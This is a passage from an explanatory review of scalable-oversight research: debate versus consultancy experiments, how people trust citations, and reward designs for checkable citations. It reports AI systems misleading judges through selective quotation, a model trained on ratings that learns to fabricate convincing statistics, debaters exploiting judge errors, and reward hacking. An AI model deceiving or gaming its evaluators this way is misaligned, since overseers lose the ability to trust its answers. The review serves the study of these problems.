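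They then rewrote the instructions to explain the labels in more detail and to remind the judge of them while it was reasoning. After that, accuracy rose when the wrong debater's quotes lost their verified labels and fell when the right debater's quotes did. A judge that follows the rule should produce both changes. But this also means that if the checking program fails to recognize a genuine quotation, such a judge will mark down the debater who was telling the truth.

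### Why judges still got it wrong

Human judges made 161 mistakes in the main test, getting 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies wrong. Khan and colleagues read the transcript for each mistake, along with the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story. They could assign more than one cause to a mistake, so the percentages below don't add up to 100.

| Cause | Share of wrong debate verdicts | Share of wrong consultancy verdicts |
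|---|---|---|
| The side with the right answer chose poor quotes | 67% | 13% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence from a wrong consultant | – | 74% |
| The debater with the right answer didn't respond properly to the opponent | 26% | – |
| The right answer was hard to show with quotes | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| The right answer was only implicit in the story | 14% | 4% |
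| The judge trusted a wrong consultant who had no plausible evidence | – | 14% |

Debaters often failed to use passages in the story that would have proved their answer right or refuted the other side. Sometimes they repeated an old quote instead of finding a new one. A model that is better at searching a text should make fewer of these mistakes, but it would also be better at finding passages to support the wrong side.

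The typical consultancy mistake is harder to fix. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided the ones that would have shown it was wrong. The judge asked for contrary evidence and got none. An honest consultant would also have given none if none existed, so the judge could not tell an honest consultant from a dishonest one. A few selected quotes are therefore weak evidence even when all of them are genuine.

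Michael and colleagues found much the same pattern with human experts, although they had only about two dozen mistakes to study under each protocol. The honest debater's poor use of evidence contributed to 46% of wrong debate verdicts, and the judge's failure to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant contributed to 52% of wrong consultancy verdicts. In a quarter of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement. Requiring a second round could prevent this.

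Some answers were hard to support with quotations. In one sample debate, the question was whether the narrator saw a certain con man as a hero. The debater who said no could quote the narrator's sarcastic remarks, but also argued that the narrator never expresses admiration for the man. No quotation can prove this, so the judge has to notice that the opponent, who has also read the story, hasn't produced an admiring passage. This kind of difficulty affected only about 3% of all debates, but the experimenters had kept only questions that every untimed reader answered correctly and considered unambiguous.

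### When the judge knows as much as the debaters

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison on nine tasks, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. On the three tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, debate beat consultancy, and it also beat answering without the article for every judge except the weakest. But all four judges did best when they read the article themselves.

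In the other tasks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, science and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate still beat consultancy on these tasks, but it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, text-only debates made it less accurate. Stronger debaters led to slightly more accurate verdicts, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY.

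Quotation checks wouldn't have prevented the 12 logic puzzle mistakes examined, because the strongest judge already had all the relevant information. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winning argument, but the judge failed to act on it.

Kenton and colleagues argue that results on QuALITY may overstate how well debate works, because the quotation tool seems to help judges more than the arguments do, and people overseeing a superhuman AI may have no such tool. This is a good reason to doubt that the results extend to debate in general. The concern matters less for raters who assess answers with citations, since a program can easily match a quote to a web page.

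Consultancy may also be too weak a baseline for debate, because its consultants defend the wrong answer half the time and real models don't. In another version of the experiment, Kenton and colleagues counted only the consultants who argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves. On the tasks with hidden articles, 88% of those answers were right, and judges did better overall with a single consultant than with a debate. But when the consultant was wrong, judges usually accepted its answer, and they were much more likely to notice the error in a debate. Training on judges' decisions can therefore make a rare error more common if judges consistently miss it.

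*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a tougher comparison called double consultancy, which earlier researchers had found to be the strongest of the alternatives they tried. The judge hears a consultant for each answer, but the consultants don't reply to each other. This setup is close to the one-turn debates that Radhakrishnan ran. If it works nearly as well as a full debate, then most of the benefit comes from seeing both sides' evidence, and a developer could skip the later rounds.

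Newer experiments without hidden texts give mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated obscure facts about science and technology. About half the human judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left another group at about 50%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. People can therefore benefit from debate without verified quotes, though these judges ended up far less accurate than those in the story experiments.

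There is some evidence on training as well. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weak judge assesses one proposed answer after seeing a critic's argument, which is closer to how developers collect ratings. Carro and colleagues describe two other recent experiments. In one, training debaters against a weaker model judge raised accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, training with debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's ratings. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing what its developers want.

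### Contested claims with cited sources

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which many judges already had opinions. They gave GPT-4o relevant sources to cite and recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged whether a claim was true, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then judged the claim again.

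Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The results for each group of consultancy sessions imply that judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right, but only about 37% of the time when the consultant was wrong. Citations did little to stop judges from following the consultant. Among judges who were right at the start and then met a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, only 49.3% were still right at the end.

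Debate helped both groups of judges by about seven percentage points. Its advantage over consultancy was large and statistically significant for people with mainstream views, who did worse after talking to a consultant. The advantage was smaller for sceptics and may have been due to chance.

This experiment is closer to real use than one about science-fiction stories, because the subject matters to people and they already have beliefs about it. But all the debaters and consultants had sources to cite, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the citations contributed. Even with citations, a persuasive model arguing alone wasn't safe to rely on.

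### A few fact checks can do harm

A judge might check some claims itself instead of depending on an opponent. A small experiment in 2026 tested this with three fictional worlds, each described in about a page. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, debated each of 106 questions about these worlds three times, and one of them always defended a wrong answer. The judge hadn't read the descriptions, but it could ask another copy of the model whether the text supported a particular statement. That copy could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

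| Checks allowed | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

With two checks, the larger judge sided with the dishonest debater in about 30 of 318 debates, compared with 6 when it couldn't check anything. The debates were the same in both cases, so the extra mistakes came from how the judge used the checks.

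Two kinds of failure explain most of the new mistakes. In the first, which accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, the judge checked a true claim by the honest debater and the checker answered "no". In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, so the checker should have answered "not addressed".

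In the second, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. When the checker confirmed it, the judge concluded that the debater's whole argument was better. About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes were like this. A genuine but irrelevant quotation could mislead a judge in the same way.

The judges chose poorly what to check, used an unreliable checker and gave too much weight to its results. The listener in Glazer and Rubinstein's model, who can check one fact out of two, never has these problems, because the check is always right and the listener knows what follows from it. More checks eventually helped the judges, but the perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates.

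The experiment used one family of fairly weak models and only three worlds. The dishonest debater was also ineffective. Without any access to the facts, the larger judge correctly identified the liar in 98% of cases, which suggests that many of the wrong answers were unconvincing from the start. Checks could therefore lower accuracy by much more than they could raise it. The results are better evidence that judges can misuse a fact check than that checks usually make judges less accurate.

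### What a story can and can't test

Reading-comprehension tasks are good for studying selective quotation because the experimenters know the right answer, the judge can't get it from memory, and a program can verify every quote. The story contains all the evidence, and both debaters have read it, so each can supply evidence the other leaves out.

A model that answers questions from the web relies on sources that may be wrong, whereas a story can't be wrong about its own plot. There may also be thousands of sources, and an opposing debater might not find the one that matters. Khan and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results would hold for a scientific debate that draws on the published literature. They also note that a model may know things from training that it can't easily cite, and a judge who trusts only quotes would give it no credit for them.

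The judges in these experiments also had no stake in the answers. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. People who already have an opinion may interpret the same quote differently.

Finally, the models' training affects how well they can lie. Khan and colleagues found that models assigned to the wrong answer often conceded, even when instructed not to. A concession reveals the right answer to the judge, which makes the protocol look more accurate than it is. The researchers reduced the problem by choosing questions with plausible wrong answers and revising the instructions many times, but they say it is unclear whether debate would work on models that really were deceptive.

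## How human raters respond to quotes and citations

In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, a model judge did best when it saw verified quotes and no arguments. Results with people are similar. Quotations can help inexperienced raters notice mistakes, while an AI's explanation makes them work faster but accept more of its errors. These results assume that raters read the evidence. Experiments suggest that most people rarely open a link, and that citations make them trust an answer more whether or not the sources support it.

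### Quotes with and without a verdict

The most detailed experiments come from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether single sentences were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as the truth. The raters were members of the public doing paid online work, and unlike the judges in most debate experiments, they could search the web.

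The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched for evidence for and against them, picked out quotations, explained what they showed, and gave a verdict. Software guaranteed the quotations were verbatim, but raters saw a notice that the evidence might still be "untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant". The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable runs agreed.

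The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average human rating. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the raters. A developer would want people to judge these hard sentences, so the researchers tested which kinds of help made people better at it.

They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. The table shows five of these groups.

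| What raters saw | Accuracy on all hard sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

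The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other figures in its row. One chart in the paper puts accuracy without help at 69.3%, but the statistical appendix gives 67.3%, and only the appendix figure fits the results in the last two columns. The gain from quotes was therefore about six percentage points, not four as the chart implies.

Only search results with quotes produced a statistically significant improvement. Quotes helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the AI was right, but they also accepted its mistakes, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance and suggest that quotes avoid it because the evidence the AI collects can be useful even when its conclusion is wrong.

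The evidence that quotes help is not very strong. The overall gain has a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. If none had any effect, the chance that at least one would look this different from no help could be as high as one in five. Quotes also did significantly better than only two of the other eight kinds of help. The harm from showing reasoning and a verdict when the AI was wrong is better established, with p-values below 0.001.

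Seeing both sides may have helped so little because these raters could look things up, unlike the judges who couldn't see the stories. The raters also had to read twice as much text as any other group, and some may have ignored it. In addition, the researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides.

### Practice and pay

The researchers also tried offering a bonus equal to a rater's hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus didn't significantly raise overall accuracy in any group. Raters without help improved from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI had got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still followed it when it was wrong. Among raters who could earn the bonus, those with quotes scored 72.4% and those without help 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

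Practice made a bigger difference than quotes. In a later round, many raters had done similar work before, and those without help judged 74.1% of the hard sentences correctly, slightly better than the less experienced raters had done with quotes. Quotes no longer gave any measurable benefit, and seeing everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

One of the paper's main results comes from combining human and AI judgments. The AI judged the sentences it was confident about, and a majority vote of raters decided the rest. This combination was right 89.3% of the time when raters had no help and 91.3% when they saw quotes. But the raters who saw quotes had more practice, because many had taken part in earlier rounds. When both groups were practised, accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotes, so much of the apparent benefit of quotes may have come from practice.

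A developer with skilled raters might gain little accuracy from showing them quotes. Every kind of help also slowed raters down. The AI fact-checker had no incentive to favor either verdict, because the researchers had trained it to look for evidence on both sides. The experiments therefore don't show how well raters would cope with a model that quotes selectively to get a high rating.

### Retrieved passages and AI explanations

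Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, tested a simpler way to find evidence. An AI had extracted facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three news articles about wildlife conservation. The researchers replaced some of these facts with plausible errors, so that about 30% of the answers people saw were wrong. They randomly assigned 162 people to check the answers using the whole article, three paragraphs that a search program had picked by matching words, or an explanation by a language model.

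| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | About 74% | About 81% | About 41% |
| Right answers rejected | About 9% | About 16% | About 2% |

The last two rows are estimates calculated from accuracy, the acceptance rate and the 30% share of wrong answers. The three groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people with explanations missed more than half of the errors. Because most answers were right, people could accept nearly all of them and still score well. A developer who measured only raters' overall accuracy would miss this problem, and a model trained on their ratings would be rewarded for most of its mistakes.

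People who read the three paragraphs were too strict. The search program sometimes left out information they needed, and Irons and colleagues suggest that people rejected answers they couldn't confirm. In disclosure theory, a judge should be this suspicious, but here the suspicion also penalized correct answers when the search had failed. The groups differed more on lists and summaries than on simple facts. On these longer answers, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations.

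The explanations were unusually misleading because the researchers had told the language model to justify each answer, right or wrong, though for some wrong answers it explained the error instead. Participants had been told that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. The experiment shows what happens when people mistake a justification of an answer for an independent check of it. A user who asks a chatbot to explain its own answer may be in a similar position.

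An older experiment found the same pattern with an AI meant to give the right verdict. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, using claims that other people had written to be deceptive. ChatGPT, which judged 78% of the claims correctly, raised people's accuracy from 59% to 74%. Reading ten Wikipedia passages instead raised it to 73% but took two and a half times as long. The two kinds of help had different effects when ChatGPT was wrong.

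| Help available | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who had both the passages and ChatGPT's explanation could have used the passages to catch its errors. They spent as long on each claim as people who had only the passages, so they probably read the passages, but they were less accurate when ChatGPT was wrong. Some participants who had trusted a wrong explanation said its quotations from the passages made it convincing. Each group had only 16 people, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

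ChatGPT has improved greatly since 2023, so its explanations would now be wrong less often, but that doesn't make people better at noticing the errors that remain. Studies by Jain and colleagues and by Irons and colleagues found that people relied too much on later models, and fewer errors may give people even less reason to check.

### Citations that people take on trust

In all of these experiments, the evidence was on the screen or one click away, and most of it was relevant. A citation in an ordinary AI answer is often just a number or a link, and the reader doesn't know what the source says. Three randomized experiments tested how such citations affect people.

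The largest study, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), used 4,927 participants chosen to represent American adults. They read AI-generated search results on questions such as whether gun control reduces crime, and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the results were. Adding reference links to the same text raised trust and made people more willing to share it. Broken or invented links raised trust about as much as valid ones. The effect of adding links was larger for people without a college degree. It was significant for only three of the nine questions, those about inflation, police oversight and AI replacing jobs. People may already have had firm opinions on the other questions, such as those on gun control and immigration.

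In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Each person saw answers with no citations, one citation or five, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while others saw citations to pages found for someone else's question. Answers with citations got higher trust ratings than answers without, but five citations did no better than one. Ding and colleagues report that even the random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones.

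It isn't obvious how participants could tell random citations from relevant ones. A citation appeared only as a number in brackets, and people had to move the mouse over it to see the address, which they did for about one answer in ten. In all the other answers the two kinds looked identical, so the gap in trust must have come from the few people who looked, from lasting suspicion after they found a bad link, or from chance. The analysis also appears to treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The larger experiment is better evidence that people give credit for bad links.

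Citations look more useful in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In this study, 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions with an AI's help. The researchers varied whether the AI's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three links. All the links were real and relevant, and they mostly led to accurate information even when the answer was wrong.

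| What came with the AI's answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An explanation made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. In their comments, 45 participants said they had rejected the AI's answer when the sources contradicted it. Another common reason, which 29 people mentioned, was that the answer had no links, although they hadn't been told to penalize missing evidence.

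Even so, links did not make people good at spotting errors. When the AI was wrong and gave links but no explanation, only 31.8% of participants ended up with the right answer. The figure is low partly because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Participants were also more confident in their final answers when a wrong answer came with links than when it came with nothing.

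These results fit together if citations make an answer look better to everyone and also give the minority who follow them a chance to find out that the answer is wrong. When the sources are accurate, the second effect can outweigh the first. Fake or irrelevant sources give people much less chance of finding the right answer, so they mostly create undeserved trust.

### What votes on AI answers show

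In the experiments on trust, participants rated answers one at a time, but reward models often learn from votes between two answers. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 such votes from users of a public website. Each user asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI systems that could search the web, and could pick the better one.

The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts each vote from the strength of the two systems and from differences between their answers:

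P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βd))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two systems, d is the difference between their answers on some feature, such as the number of citations, and β is how strongly that feature predicts votes. The researchers put the differences on a common scale. The β for the number of citations is 0.209, so if two systems are equally strong and d is 1, the answer with more citations wins about 55% of the time.

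For about 800 conversations, a language model also compared each claim with the page it cited and classified the citation as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. The coefficients were 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, which correspond to winning about 57.2% and 56.7% of votes when two systems are evenly matched. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. If voters had been checking sources, supporting citations should have helped far more than irrelevant ones, and contradicting ones should have lost votes.

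These figures show only that citations and votes are correlated, as Miroyan and colleagues say. Nobody tested whether adding irrelevant citations to an answer won it more votes. Users also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of every kind. A system that reads more pages may both write a better answer and cite more pages. One system won 63.9% of its contests when it took in a large amount of search material, compared with 57.6% for a version that took in less. The "irrelevant" label also covers pages on a related subject and claims that go slightly beyond their source, and a user might find some of those pages useful.

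The large trust experiment makes the simple explanation more plausible, because researchers added bad links without changing the text, and trust rose. Together, the two sources of evidence make it likely that some votes for irrelevant citations were undeserved, but they don't show how many.

### Experts who prefer fewer citations

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found what seems to be the opposite among researchers judging answers to scientific questions. Their main dataset, SciArena, has 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and a smaller one, ResearchQA, has 169 by PhD-level annotators. Both groups could consult the cited sources.

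Hou and colleagues measured the number of citations in each answer separately from their diversity, which they defined as

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one source eight times scores 0. An answer that cites four sources once each scores 2, and so does one that cites the same four sources twice each.

In SciArena, a one-standard-deviation increase in diversity went with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance. In ResearchQA, the same increases went with an 11.7-point higher chance for diversity and a 6.5-point lower chance for the number of citations. ResearchQA's judges also marked answers down by about 10 points for a one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list.

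This result conflicts with Search Arena less than it appears to. Because the analysis holds diversity fixed, the penalty for more citations falls mainly on answers that cite the same sources repeatedly. If an answer cited ten different pages once each, the high count would lower its rating, but the high diversity would raise it. Search Arena's users might also have disliked repetition, but its analysis counted citations without measuring their diversity.

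Expertise may explain some of the remaining difference. Researchers can often recognize a paper from its authors and date and know whether it is relevant, which members of the public can't do with an unfamiliar web address. But the experts were also answering a different kind of question, and neither dataset compares experts with non-experts on the same answers.

Access to sources is a weaker explanation, because judges who can open a source may not do so. Hou and colleagues warn that experts can also judge citations lazily. The penalty for mismatched references doesn't show that anyone read a source either, since a judge can see that reference 7 is missing without opening references 1 to 6.

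How the systems found their sources probably matters as well. In SciArena, both systems answered from the same retrieved documents, so more citations didn't mean a more thorough search. In Search Arena, each system did its own search, so a longer list of citations could be a sign of better research, and voters who favoured it might have been using a sensible shortcut. That shortcut would stop working if a model learned to add citations without doing the research.

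Hou and colleagues also gave the same comparisons to four open AI models, which couldn't open the sources. The models preferred diverse citations too, but didn't clearly penalize mismatched references as people did. The researchers then altered the reference list of one answer in each pair. When they scrambled the words in the titles or changed the publication years, the models became 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer that answer. When they swapped the web addresses so that titles pointed to the wrong papers, the drop was only 2 to 4 points and was significant for just two models. A model judge that can't open links can detect a reference that looks odd, but will usually miss one that links to the wrong source.

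### How often people open links

The benefits of citations depend on people using them, and the experiments that measured this use found that people usually don't check the sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, participants clicked on at least one source in 22% to 28% of the tasks that included sources. They were no more likely to click when the AI was wrong.

Ding and colleagues found even less checking, although participants only had to move the mouse to see a citation's address, which is a much weaker check than reading the page. They checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and about 42% of participants checked at least once during the experiment.

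People gave lower trust ratings to answers they had checked. Doubt may have led them to check, or what they found may have lowered their trust. When people checked a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as other participants trusted answers with no citations, which suggests that checking can remove undeserved trust. But people chose when to check, so this comparison can't establish whether checking lowered their trust.

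Li and Aral, by contrast, found that people who trusted the AI's results more also clicked on them more, but spent less time on them. The two findings may describe different behaviour. Hovering over a citation number mostly shows where a claim came from, while people may click on a search result to read more about the subject. Both findings are only correlations between checking and trust. An experiment that made a random half of the participants open the sources could show whether checking changes trust.

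Some of the better results for evidence come from people who had to look at it. Irons and colleagues discarded responses from participants who hadn't opened enough of the supporting material, and replaced those who repeatedly failed to do so. Their finding that people with retrieved passages caught about 81% of errors therefore applies to raters who read the passages. All of these participants were paid to do short online tasks. Professional raters with clear instructions might check evidence more often, and ordinary users in a hurry might check it less.

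A rater who seldom opens links is unlikely to find one fake link among several. Suppose a rater opens a link in a quarter of answers, and then opens only one, chosen at random. If one of an answer's five links is fake, the rater has a 1/4 × 1/5, or 5%, chance of finding it. A program can test all five links every time, which would leave raters more time to read the sources.

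## Training models with rewards for checkable citations

Raters who seldom open links approve bad citations as well as good ones, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to supply either. Since 2021, developers have tried to prevent this by making the quality of the evidence part of the reward. Models trained this way cite sources that support their claims more often than before. The effect on how many of their answers are true depends on what else the reward measures.

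### Rewards without a check on evidence

Wen and colleagues show what can happen when the reward doesn't test the evidence. They first trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, to imitate answers and arguments from Michael and colleagues' experiments with human debaters. They then trained it with two different reward models. One had learned from public votes on chatbot answers, and the other from people who had judged arguments on similar reading questions with no time limit. In a separate experiment, they rewarded a programming model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem.

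| Basis of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public votes on chatbot answers | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Untimed judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Two simple tests of a program | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of right answers barely changed in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it failed.

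Untimed feedback didn't prevent the problem. On the reading questions, evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, so they weren't putting in less effort. With the reward based on public votes, 76% of them made more mistakes after the training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being right instead, its accuracy improved and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often, so the fault lay in what the reward measured.

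The model invented evidence both before and after training, but the invented evidence became more convincing. Before training, it was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer. After training, in one case about open-access journals, the model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The model also selected real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and even evaluators who tried to check them had trouble.

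### Quotes that the model can't invent

WebGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 in 2021, was an early attempt to show raters evidence. As Menick and colleagues describe it, the model learned from human demonstrations to query a search engine several times and collect short quotes. It then wrote an answer that linked its claims to those quotes. Raters judged the whole answer, and their preferences trained a reward model. Google's LaMDA, from about the same time, gave only a web address, so users had to find the relevant passage themselves.

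DeepMind's GopherCite followed in 2022. It passed the user's question to Google Search, read long extracts from the results, and produced a short answer with one quote. The output followed a fixed pattern, with the claim in angle brackets, the document's title in round brackets and the quote in square brackets, so software could separate the claim from its evidence.

The pattern also allowed control over the quote as the model wrote it. A language model builds text in small pieces, choosing each from a list of likely continuations. While a quote is open, constrained sampling allows only continuations that match the retrieved document. Without this constraint, the largest model copied quotes perfectly only about 75% of the time, even after training on good examples.

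Raters then judged whether each response was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether it was "supported", meaning the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. An answer could pass one test and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does. The quote supported this answer, but the answer wasn't plausible because it didn't explain why. When asked the date on which the pubs ran dry in a certain poem, GopherCite gave a date that wasn't in the quoted lines, so the answer was plausible but unsupported.

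Raters also chose the better of two responses. Menick and colleagues kept only raters who agreed with the researchers' choices at least 85% of the time on a test set. They trained a reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs to predict which response people would prefer and whether a response was both plausible and supported. The reward model was given only the chosen quote, as the raters were, so neither could detect when the rest of a document contradicted it.

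The developers trained GopherCite to score higher on this reward model. They also had the system write many responses and show the one that scored highest. The table gives the share of responses that raters found both plausible and supported. The first set of questions, from Natural Questions, mostly has short factual answers. The second, from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", needs explanations.

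| System | Factual questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, quotes guaranteed genuine | – | 20.7% |
| Trained on approved examples | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Then trained with the reward model | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Highest-scoring of many responses | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Reference answer and evidence from people | 83.5% | – |

In the first row, raters rejected almost four in five responses even though the constraint had ruled out invented quotes. A simple program that attached the sentences most similar in wording to the answer did better, at 42.1%. The later gains came because the model learned from ratings to choose quotes that supported the answer.

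These figures come from only 115 factual questions and 121 requests for explanations, so each is uncertain by about six to eight points. The requests for explanations were also easier to support than usual, because the researchers kept only those whose top answer on Reddit included a link.

### Declining to answer

GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when the reward model scored its best response below a cut-off that developers could adjust. When it declined about 30% of questions, raters approved more than 90% of its remaining factual answers and more than 80% of its explanations.

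Declining questions removes good answers as well as bad ones. If the system attempted 100 factual questions, it would give about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. If it attempted only 70 of them and got 90% right, it would give 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, avoiding 13 bad answers but losing 17 good ones. The tradeoff is better for explanations. Attempting all 100 would give 67 good answers, and attempting 70 would give 56, which avoids 19 bad answers and loses 11 good ones.

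The reward model's score was a better guide to which questions to decline than the probability GopherCite assigned to its own answer. A check on evidence can therefore be useful after training as well as during it. But the reward model predicted what raters would approve, so a false but well-supported answer would still pass the check.

### Supported answers that weren't true

GopherCite showed this weakness on the misleading questions in TruthfulQA. Raters found most of its answers supported but only 22.2% truthful and informative, about the same as the 21.2% for the original Gopher model, which had not been trained to support its answers.

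The share of truthful answers fell from 31.0% for the original model to 22.4% for GopherCite. Answers that were true but uninformative made up 9.8 percentage points of the original model's score and 0.2 points of GopherCite's. The training taught GopherCite to answer every question directly, and direct answers to these questions were usually wrong. Menick and colleagues didn't let it decline questions in this test.

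Some of GopherCite's failures came from taking fiction literally. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked this as supported, although their comments suggest that they knew such claims weren't literally true. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of these ratings.

### Scoring the citations in a long report

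GopherCite gave a short answer with one quote, which a person could check in about a minute. Deep research agents search repeatedly and write long reports, which are much harder to check. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained one such agent, the open model DR Tulu, from a model with eight billion parameters. Its reports on scientific questions average about 1,900 words and 36 citations. During training, other language models score the reports, so their mistakes affect the reward.

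Most of DR Tulu's reward comes from a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A separate reward covers citations. Each passage that the search tools return has an identifying code, and the model cites a passage by attaching its code to a claim. The first part of the citation reward checks that the codes are real:

V = cited passages that exist / all passages cited

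V is 0 if the report cites nothing. The second part gives each claim two scores. The support score, r, is 1 if the cited passages together fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. The relevance score, p, is 1 if the passages are relevant and 0 if they aren't. A claim without a citation gets p = 1, with r = 1 if it needs no citation and r = 0 if it does. The program combines the scores for each claim and averages the results:

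f = 2rp / (r + p)

citation reward = 0.6 × (average f) + 0.4 × V

When both scores are 0, f is 0. Suppose a report makes four claims and cites three passages, one of which doesn't exist.

| Claim | Citation | r | p | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Full support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | Partial support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Third | Invented code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | None, and none needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

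The average f is 0.67 and V is 2/3, so the reward is also 0.67. If the model dropped the invented code but kept the third claim, V would rise to 1 and the reward to 0.80. If it dropped the claim as well, the reward would be 0.93. The formula therefore discourages both fabricated support and claims that the model can't back up.

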